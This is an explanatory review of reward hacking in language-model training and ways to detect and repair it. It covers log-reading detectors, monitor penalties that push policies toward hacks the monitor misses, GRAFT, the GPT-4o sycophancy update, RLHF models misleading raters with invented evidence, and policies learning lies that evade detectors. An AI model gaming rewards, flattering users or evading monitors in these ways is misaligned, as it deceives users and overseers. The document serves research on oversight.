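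Two curves that rise and then flatten will correlate strongly almost regardless of the cause, so the timing of the peak is more informative than the correlation. A margin of 100 steps is about a fifth of these runs, which is fairly loose, but the results for the larger policies are somewhat reassuring. In the weak-judge medical runs, the two peaks fell on the same step for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies and 75 steps apart for the largest. Stopping at the gap's peak would have lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13%, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training score was highest. Even the later stop lowered the panel's score only slightly, though it lost part of the smallest policy's gain on HealthBench.

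Mahmoud and colleagues checked two ways in which the measure could mislead. First, the gap could close because the answers written with the rubric get worse rather than because the others improve. That didn't happen. In the two weak-judge runs, the panel's score for these answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Second, the gap could close because answers grow longer and fill with predictable text. But answers grew most under the weak judge, where the gap stalled.

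This measure also misses flaws in the rubric. If a rubric rewards padding, a policy that learns to pad writes answers closer to those it would write with the rubric in view, so the gap closes. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept improving to the end even though the rubrics were flawed. The measure is best used as a low-compute warning that the policy is no longer learning from the rubric. All the evidence for it comes from Qwen2.5 policies, with one training run per setting.

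### An agent that reads the training log

All these measurements require someone to choose the prompts, judges and features in advance. Wang and colleagues tested whether a language model agent could find reward hacking just by reading the log of a run. The agent is given the training step, prompt, response, score and rubric, which any developer would have. It is not given CHERRL's clean score, the bonus for the planted feature or any description of the bias.

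The agent first compares early and late responses and guesses what has changed. It then writes small programs to count the suspected behavior at different steps, narrows down the range of steps where the behavior becomes more common, and reads high-scoring responses from that range. Finally, it reports a step at which hacking began, with evidence, or raises no alarm if no guess holds up.

Wang and colleagues ran it on the six CHERRL runs in which the policy had taken up the planted feature. The table compares its dates with those of Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on an Opus model, and with a simpler monitor that reads three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps:

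| Run | Onset (range) | Log-reading agent | Claude Code | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| Instructions, layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | No alarm |
| Medical, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | No alarm |
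| Medical, blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | No alarm |

The agent's date fell within the range in four runs and was 5 or 6 steps early in the other two. It was furthest from the main onset in the layout run, at 82 steps, where the habit developed so gradually that the range covers 142 steps. The work cost about 5 cents per run, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code on Opus.

The simple monitor used the same underlying model as the agent, so its three misses probably come from how it read the log. It looked at each step separately, and a friendly closing phrase seems unremarkable unless you know that it was rare 100 steps earlier. When the monitor was also given the scores, it still missed three runs, and its dates for the others were less accurate.

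The agent was better at identifying when a habit began than what the habit was. In the medical run that rewarded certain words, it described the main problem as growing length, and a version built on another model described it as self-praise, although both cited the right phrase as evidence. In the medical self-praise run, that second version dated the start of the exploit to within a step but labelled it a formatting template. A developer who relied only on the label to repair the evaluator would have fixed the wrong problem.

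The agent's false alarm rate is unknown because every run in the test contained hacking. CHERRL also produced two runs in which the policy never adopted the planted feature. These could have been used to test for false alarms, but Wang and colleagues do not report the agent's verdict on them. The closest available evidence is how far ahead of the actual onset of hacking each detector placed it. The agent was never more than 6 steps early, and the version using the other model was never more than 15. Claude Code was 180 steps early in the layout run with an Opus model and 302 steps early in the medical self-praise run with a smaller model. A general coding agent may therefore mistake an ordinary change in style for an exploit, which would be a false alarm in a run without hacking.

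The agent also read the logs after training had finished, so it could compare logs from before the habit appeared with logs from when it was widespread. Those later logs don't exist yet during a live run, which makes it harder to detect that a run has just begun to go wrong than to work out afterwards when it did.

### Going back and repairing the evaluator

Once the signs consistently indicate reward hacking, the safest first move is to pause training and return to a checkpoint from before the behavior began to spread, which may be well before anyone noticed it. The behavior can spread quickly. In CHERRL's medical run with certain words, the share of responses with the feature rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111. A developer who checks every 25 steps could find the behavior uncommon at one check and dominant at the next, so it helps to save checkpoints often and keep them.

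If the run had nearly reached its best gold score, the developer can keep that checkpoint and end the training. Continuing makes sense only with a different evaluator, since the policy would learn the same exploit again under the old one. The responses that exposed the exploit can help repair the evaluator, whether through a rewritten criterion, a veto or new training pairs for a reward model. They can also help test the repair, because the repaired evaluator should score honest responses from before the hacking began above hacked ones from after it. A developer can check this on saved responses without further training.

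Fixing one loophole may not end the hacking, since the policies that Lyu and colleagues studied soon found another. The developer should keep up the checkpoint routine after a fix.

### Why discarding and penalising can teach concealment

A developer can often detect some cases of an exploit automatically, using a monitor such as a keyword search or a judge that checks for it. The developer can then discard flagged responses or lower their rewards without changing the evaluator. This works only on the cases the monitor catches, and it increases the relative reward for exploits the monitor misses.

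Suppose the policy writes four replies to the parent of the feverish baby. Two are honest. The other two praise themselves, and the judge overrates both, but the monitor recognises only the cruder one. The table shows the advantages that GRPO calculates if the developer does nothing, sets the flagged reply's score to zero, or removes it from the group:

| Reply | Score | No action | Flagged reply scores 0 | Flagged reply removed |
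|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | −1.00 | +0.08 | −0.71 |
| Honest | 0.5 | −1.00 | +0.08 | −0.71 |
| Crude self-praise, flagged | 0.9 | +1.00 | −1.49 | None |
| Subtle self-praise, not flagged | 0.9 | +1.00 | +1.33 | +1.41 |

Either measure stops training from reinforcing the crude version. But the subtle version now scores further above its group's average, so training reinforces it more strongly. Over many steps, the policy shifts from the exploit the monitor catches to the one it misses. The result looks like concealment, but it can happen without any intention to hide, as long as the policy occasionally writes the subtle version.

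Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, observed this in an environment called Countdown-Code. The policy must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target and return it as a short program with a test. The reward depends only on whether the program passes that test. An honest solution passes, but the policy can also pass by writing a test that accepts anything, dropping the test's check that each number appears only once, or solving an easier problem than the one set. The researchers used a monitor that always recognises the first of these exploits and never the other two.

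Without any intervention, Qwen3-8B learned to return a test that accepts anything on most problems. When responses flagged by a monitor were penalized, it completely stopped doing this, but instead removed the check on repeated numbers in about 26% of responses. The size of the penalty made no real difference. The monitor missed this new hack, so a developer relying on it alone would have seen the number of hacks fall to zero and might have concluded that the model had stopped hacking. Developers therefore can't measure success with a monitor that feeds into the reward, and need a separate one that training never uses.

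The same thing happened in six toy environments with a policy of only 135 million parameters. In one, the reward gave extra credit for any of four emphatic words, and the monitor recognised three. When detected hacks were penalised, the policy consistently used the fourth word. Across all six environments, both penalties and discarding produced a policy that hacked often, almost always in ways the monitor missed.

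Ward and colleagues chose these artificial environments because penalties fail in them, so the results don't show how often this happens in practice. They cite other work, including *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, showing that including a monitor's verdicts in the reward can reinforce misbehaviour the monitor misses. In a shorter account of the same project, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026), Hu, Ward and colleagues point out that a monitor can be useful early in training but fail to detect misbehaviour later.

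Penalties are still useful in some cases. Dynalize's penalties raised quality by outside measures, probably because a large model kept looking for new faults and adding them to the list, a protection that a fixed monitor lacks. A penalty is safest when the monitor catches nearly every form of the exploit, as with a length limit, and riskiest when the exploit can be worded in many ways, like flattery.

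### Confining the hack to removable parameters

Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), which leaves each response's reward unchanged and uses an imperfect monitor only to decide which of the model's parameters learn from that response.

The method freezes the original model and adds two adapters of equal size, made of extra neurons in every layer. The retain adapter is for wanted behaviour and the forget adapter is for unwanted behaviour. During training, the policy generates responses with both adapters switched on. Both learn from each response unless the monitor flags it, in which case only the forget adapter learns from it, at double strength. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter before using the model.

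Deleting half of what was learned could damage the model, so GRAFT also trains the retain adapter on its own in an anchor environment, a similar task where the known exploits are impossible. For Countdown-Code, the anchor environment was a set of ordinary programming problems.

With both adapters on, the policy in Countdown-Code returned meaningless tests in up to 38% of responses. Removing the forget adapter cut hacking of every kind to nearly zero. In a version of the task that can't be hacked, the remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model, which was about as good as the best alternative. Much of the protection came from choosing which adapter each update went to. When the researchers trained both adapters on every response and then removed one, the model solved problems equally well but still hacked about 22% of the time.

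It is not obvious why this also prevents exploits that the monitor misses, since those still earn full reward and still train both adapters. In Countdown-Code, the policy probably never learned the other exploits because it was already getting its reward through the one the monitor recognises. A penalty takes away that reward, so training favours other ways of getting it. That explanation can't account for the results in some of the toy environments, where the policy used undetected exploits throughout training and still exploited much less after the forget adapter was removed. The forget adapter may have learned something there that detected and undetected exploits have in common, though Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for this weak.

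The largest GRAFT experiment used no reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents, half of which contained reward hacking, and labeled only a fifth of the hacked records for GRAFT. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that asked it to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated, while the model before fine-tuning and a model trained on perfectly cleaned data each cheated about 30% of the time. GRAFT also solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on cleaned data. Without the prompt, most methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each result comes from one training run. The researchers also point out that refusing to cheat on request is not clearly desirable, since the model is then not doing what the user asked.

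GRAFT is a promising idea for open-ended tasks, but nobody has tested it on them. The reinforcement learning experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and their monitors were simple programs with one well-defined blind spot, whereas a judge that looks for flattery or invented authority makes many kinds of errors. The method often performed somewhat worse than a penalty. It can fail outright if the policy ends up only hacking, because no honest responses remain to learn from. It can also remove useful skills that ended up in the forget adapter.

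The anchor environment may be the hardest part of GRAFT to transfer to open-ended tasks. Removing it made no significant difference in Countdown-Code, but performance fell almost to zero in two of the toy environments. An essay or medical task on which no exploit works would need an evaluator without exploitable flaws, and a developer who had one would not need GRAFT. Developers could instead use the same task with a penalty for flagged responses. This worked in the toy environments, but it brings back some of the pressure on the model to hide reward hacking.

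GRAFT also needs a monitor that recognises at least some of the hacking. The blog post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tries to avoid the need for labelled examples by preparing one adapter in advance to represent hacking. This method suppressed about 63% of the hacking, while earlier methods that use labels suppressed nearly all of it. Even a partial remedy could be useful against an exploit that nobody has yet described.

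### Whether hacking spreads to other behaviour

How early a checkpoint a developer should return to depends partly on whether learning an exploit changes the model's other behavior. The evidence, some of which comes from coding tasks, is mixed. Ward and colleagues cite research, including *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), which suggests that models that learn to hack may go on to deceive people or sabotage research. In their own Countdown-Code experiment, however, the policy used one exploit heavily during GRAFT training without taking up the two others available on every problem. Results also differ on open-ended tasks. After medical training in CHERRL, the self-praising policy scored 3.3 on WritingBench, compared with 4.1 for the cleanly trained one, so the damage reached a kind of task it had not trained on. The policy that had learned blessing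 phrases scored 4.0. These scores measure quality and would not reveal deception. The wider effects of an exploit may depend largely on whether the policy has picked up a single habit or has learned to pursue reward in general, and Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, propose a way to measure the latter. While the question is open, restarting from a checkpoint saved before the exploit appeared is safer than training the habit away, because a penalty on the visible habit may leave any other changes in place.

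## Checking the finished model with human raters and outside benchmarks

When training ends, the developer must decide whether the new model is better than the one it would replace. The training judge's scores can't show this, and a gold judge used to choose the checkpoint is no longer an independent check, so developers use human raters and public benchmarks. Both can still give misleading results, even if the model was never trained on their ratings or scores.

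### Raters who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy using a reward model of people's preferences. They chose tasks with known answers so they could check the raters as well as the models. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote short programs.

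They trained the question-answering model once with a reward model built from people's verdicts on such arguments, and once with a general one built from votes on the public site Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. This reward agreed with raters' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as raters agreed with one another (0.63).

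The raters did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes and could run the code. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
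|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the first setting, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. They still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the raters devised.

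Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary training caused this. They read the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. The policy could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't identify correct answers, so the policy was mainly left to learn persuasiveness.

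They repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both the policy and the reward model the whole passage. They also used a newer policy and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains most of the failure to improve, but not all of the original result.

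The replication covers one of the three settings and has no human raters. The programming runs had a milder form of the same flaw. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit, and a tight output limit may have encouraged dense code. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team regards the restrictions as a deliberate imitation of real raters, who can't check long documents either. The original paper does not mention the restrictions.

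The criticism greatly weakens the case that standard training teaches models to mislead people. The raters still made mistakes, whatever caused the models to write as they did. A passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read, but the raters had three minutes. Developers of open-ended models can easily recreate the flaw in the reward, for example by asking a judge to grade a research summary without the paper. Both the judge and the raters need the source, and the raters need time to read it.

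### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial model also passed its checks and then failed in use. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several adjustments, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

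Before the release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and no evaluation required for release measured it. OpenAI released the model based on the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision.

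The A/B test was less independent than it looked, because the company's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that training had just begun to reward. A model that had learned to earn approving clicks would do well on such a test. Users also click before they know how the advice turns out. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

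OpenAI then changed its release process. Behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch based on qualitative evidence, even when the A/B results are good. The company also added sycophancy evaluations, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early testing phase for some releases. Neither account includes evaluation scores or the weight of the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the damage came from the thumbs data.

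A tester's vague unease is weak evidence, but a developer can turn it into a test. For example, if the model seems too agreeable to the tester, the developer can collect prompts in which the user is plainly wrong or about to do something rash, then compare how the old and new versions respond.

### Designing the comparison

A sound test uses prompts that had no role in training the model, writing the rubrics or choosing the checkpoint. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints on one set of prompts partly selects for luck on those prompts, just as best-of-n sampling selects for a judge's errors.

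Raters should see the old and new models' replies side by side, unlabelled and in random order, and say which they prefer. They should do this before seeing any rubric, since the panel in the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues reversed its preference once the rubric was gone. If the true share of comparisons that the new model wins is $p$, leaving out ties, the number needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result is about

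$$n \approx \frac{2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

Detecting a win rate of 60% requires about 200 comparisons, and detecting one of 55% requires about 800. Many published human evaluations are much smaller and can detect only large differences.

Longer replies may win because of their length. To estimate how much length matters, the developer can fit

$$P(\text{new reply wins}) = \sigma(a + b\,\Delta L)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model, $\Delta L$ is how many hundred words longer the new reply is, and $a$ measures the preference at equal length. Suppose $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.15$. The new model then wins 69% of comparisons in which its reply is 400 words longer, but only 55% at equal length. If nearly all the new replies are longer, the data say little about equal lengths, and it is safer to give both models the same word limit. Showing both replies in plain text similarly removes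 the effect of headings and bullet points. Since extra length sometimes carries useful content, the developer should report the uncorrected result too.

An overall preference can hide factual errors. For medical advice or research summaries, experts should also split a sample of replies into separate claims and check each one against a source. Suppose the old reply about the feverish baby makes 10 claims, one of them false, and the new reply makes 25, two of them false. The share of false claims has fallen from 10% to 8%, but the parent now reads twice as many errors. The experts should record both the number and the share of false claims, and note which errors could cause harm.

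Checking claims is slow, so a public benchmark is useful for broader coverage. Its judge, like a gold judge, should come from an unrelated model family. Someone should also read a few dozen of the highest-scoring answers before trusting the overall score, because the policy that cited made-up rules also fooled the judge on Arena-Hard.

### How closely experts agree

Experts disagree even when they have enough time. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, each on whether a response met one criterion. Usually two physicians judged the same response on each criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

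Much of the agreement in the other 77.5% would be expected by chance. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people giving verdicts at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Correcting for this gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.37, far below the 0.88 between a judge and human graders in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, which used reference answers.

Disagreement between physicians also limits how well their verdicts can test a judge. When two physicians split, any verdict from the judge matches one and contradicts the other. If every case had two physicians and they split on 22.5% of cases, even an ideal judge could match at most $1 - 0.225/2$, or about 89%, of individual verdicts. HealthBench found that its model grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. This is a good result, but a judge with a small, consistent bias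 that training would exploit can also achieve it.

Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so finding stricter or more lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate barely changed. A developer with a fixed budget for ratings therefore does better to cover many prompts than to collect many ratings on a few, as long as enough prompts are rated twice to measure agreement.

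Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or left out relevant context, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where neither applied. For example, "My baby has a fever" leaves out the baby's age, which good advice depends on. Adding the age would probably bring the raters closer together, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. But real parents leave such details out, and a test with only complete prompts can't measure whether the model asks for them. It is better to keep some incomplete prompts and agree beforehand on what a good reply should do.

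### Written critiques

Raters may catch more errors with help. The simplest form of help is a list of possible faults, written by another model, for the rater to check. This lets raters spend their limited time on the doubtful passages. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on such aids has not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, though they note that Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study of critiques is an exception.

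A developer can cheaply test whether critiques help raters find errors by planting known errors in good answers and giving critiques to half of the raters. The developer should also count false alarms, since a critic that flags everything would catch the planted errors too.

If critiques influenced a policy's reward, the policy could learn to exploit them, because training would favour errors that the critic overlooks. A critic rewarded for persuading raters could learn to report plausible faults that don't exist. Critiques are safer in a single final test because neither model can adapt during it, though a critic related to the policy may still share its blind spots.

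### Training for answers that are easy to check

Another approach is to train the policy to write answers whose errors are easy to spot. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions were correct more often, but they became so strange that people given 45 seconds per solution were worse than before at judging whether they were correct.

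Their remedy uses a large model, called the prover, and a much smaller judge. The prover plays two roles. In the helpful role, it tries to write correct solutions that convince the judge, and in the sneaky role, wrong solutions that do. Each round first trains the judge to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including those from earlier rounds. It then trains the prover with the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

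where $V'$ is the judge's score minus the average for the solutions sampled together. A correct solution that scores 0.6 above average earns the helpful prover 0.6. A wrong one with the same score costs it 0.6, but would earn the sneaky prover 0.6.

As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the judge. People also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had involved no human raters. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and more often correct. But its accuracy was about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained on correctness alone, a loss the researchers call the legibility tax.

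Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the legibility tax by using two models. A solver works out the problem, and a translator rewrites the solution so that a small judge can check it, keeping the same answer. In their experiments, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, while a single prover trained to do both was right 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on human readers, and they suspect that part of the single prover's low score came from not letting it reason first.

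A policy can exploit the small judge, and the sneaky prover is meant to do so. Its successes can train the next judge only because an answer key shows which solutions are wrong. Kirchner and colleagues also tried using the judge's score alone as the reward, whether or not the solution was correct. The judge became somewhat harder to fool, but a pilot study with design flaws found no significant change in people's accuracy. In tests of judge size, training became unstable when the judge was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, and a judge the same size as the prover did not become more robust.

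Essays and medical replies have no answer key, so the method does not apply to them directly. Without a key, rewarding the policy for answers that seem easy to check could teach it to write short numbered steps that look verifiable but are false. Developers might train the policy to write checkable answers on tasks with known answers and hope that the habit spreads to other tasks, which Kirchner and colleagues suggest but did not test. The translator's approach may suit research summaries better, because a second model links each claim to the passage that supports it and a rater can check that passage.

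### Lie detectors in preference labelling

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to decide which responses an expert needed to review before a reward model learned from the labels. The detector is a probe trained on the model's internal activations for responses that people have labelled truthful or deceptive. Cundy and Gleave built 65,000 examples, each with a prompt containing a sensitive fact, such as an app's mistake, and two replies, one that admits the fact and one that denies it.

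Simulated labellers valued a truthful reply at 1, a lie the detector missed at 2, and a lie it caught at −1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a missed lie is preferred to a truthful reply 73% of the time, and a caught lie 12% of the time. If the detector catches 70% of lies, the truthful reply wins about 70% of comparisons, so a model should do better by being honest.

With detection rates below about 70%, GRPO produced policies that lied in more than 85% of their responses. A typical lie scored lower than a truthful response, but the policy could try many lies and keep the kind that the detector missed. DPO, which learns from fixed pairs instead of sampling new responses, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. A higher detection rate or a stronger KL penalty also made GRPO policies honest. The lie detector can therefore become another evaluator that the policy exploits, even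 though the policy never trains directly on the detector's output.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They set the detector to catch 99% of lies and held the KL divergence near 0.15. Undetected deception fell from 34% of responses for the smallest model to 14% for the largest, partly because the larger models lied less even before reinforcement learning. Rejecting every flagged response without expert review worked about as well and cost less.

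The detector was much less useful on unfamiliar text. When its training data matched the task and it caught 90% of lies, it wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of truthful responses from models above 1 billion parameters. After training on a different dataset, it wrongly flagged more than 30% of the Qwen models' truthful responses at the same detection rate. A detector trained on other models' writing flagged over half of an 8-billion-parameter model's own truthful responses at high detection rates. A developer who automatically rejects flagged responses would therefore penalise honest answers.

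Hollinsworth and colleagues tested only lies that contradict the prompt, which are unusually clear, and always compared a lie with the truth. They ran few experiments at the largest model size and did not test reasoning models. Wen and colleagues found that a similar probe almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than chance on the wrong programs from their own trained model. A model may write a wrong answer without representing it internally as a lie, and most padding, flattery and overconfidence in open-ended replies does not contradict the prompt. A developer can still use a detector to choose which replies experts should check first, and have them also check a random sample of unflagged replies to see what it misses.
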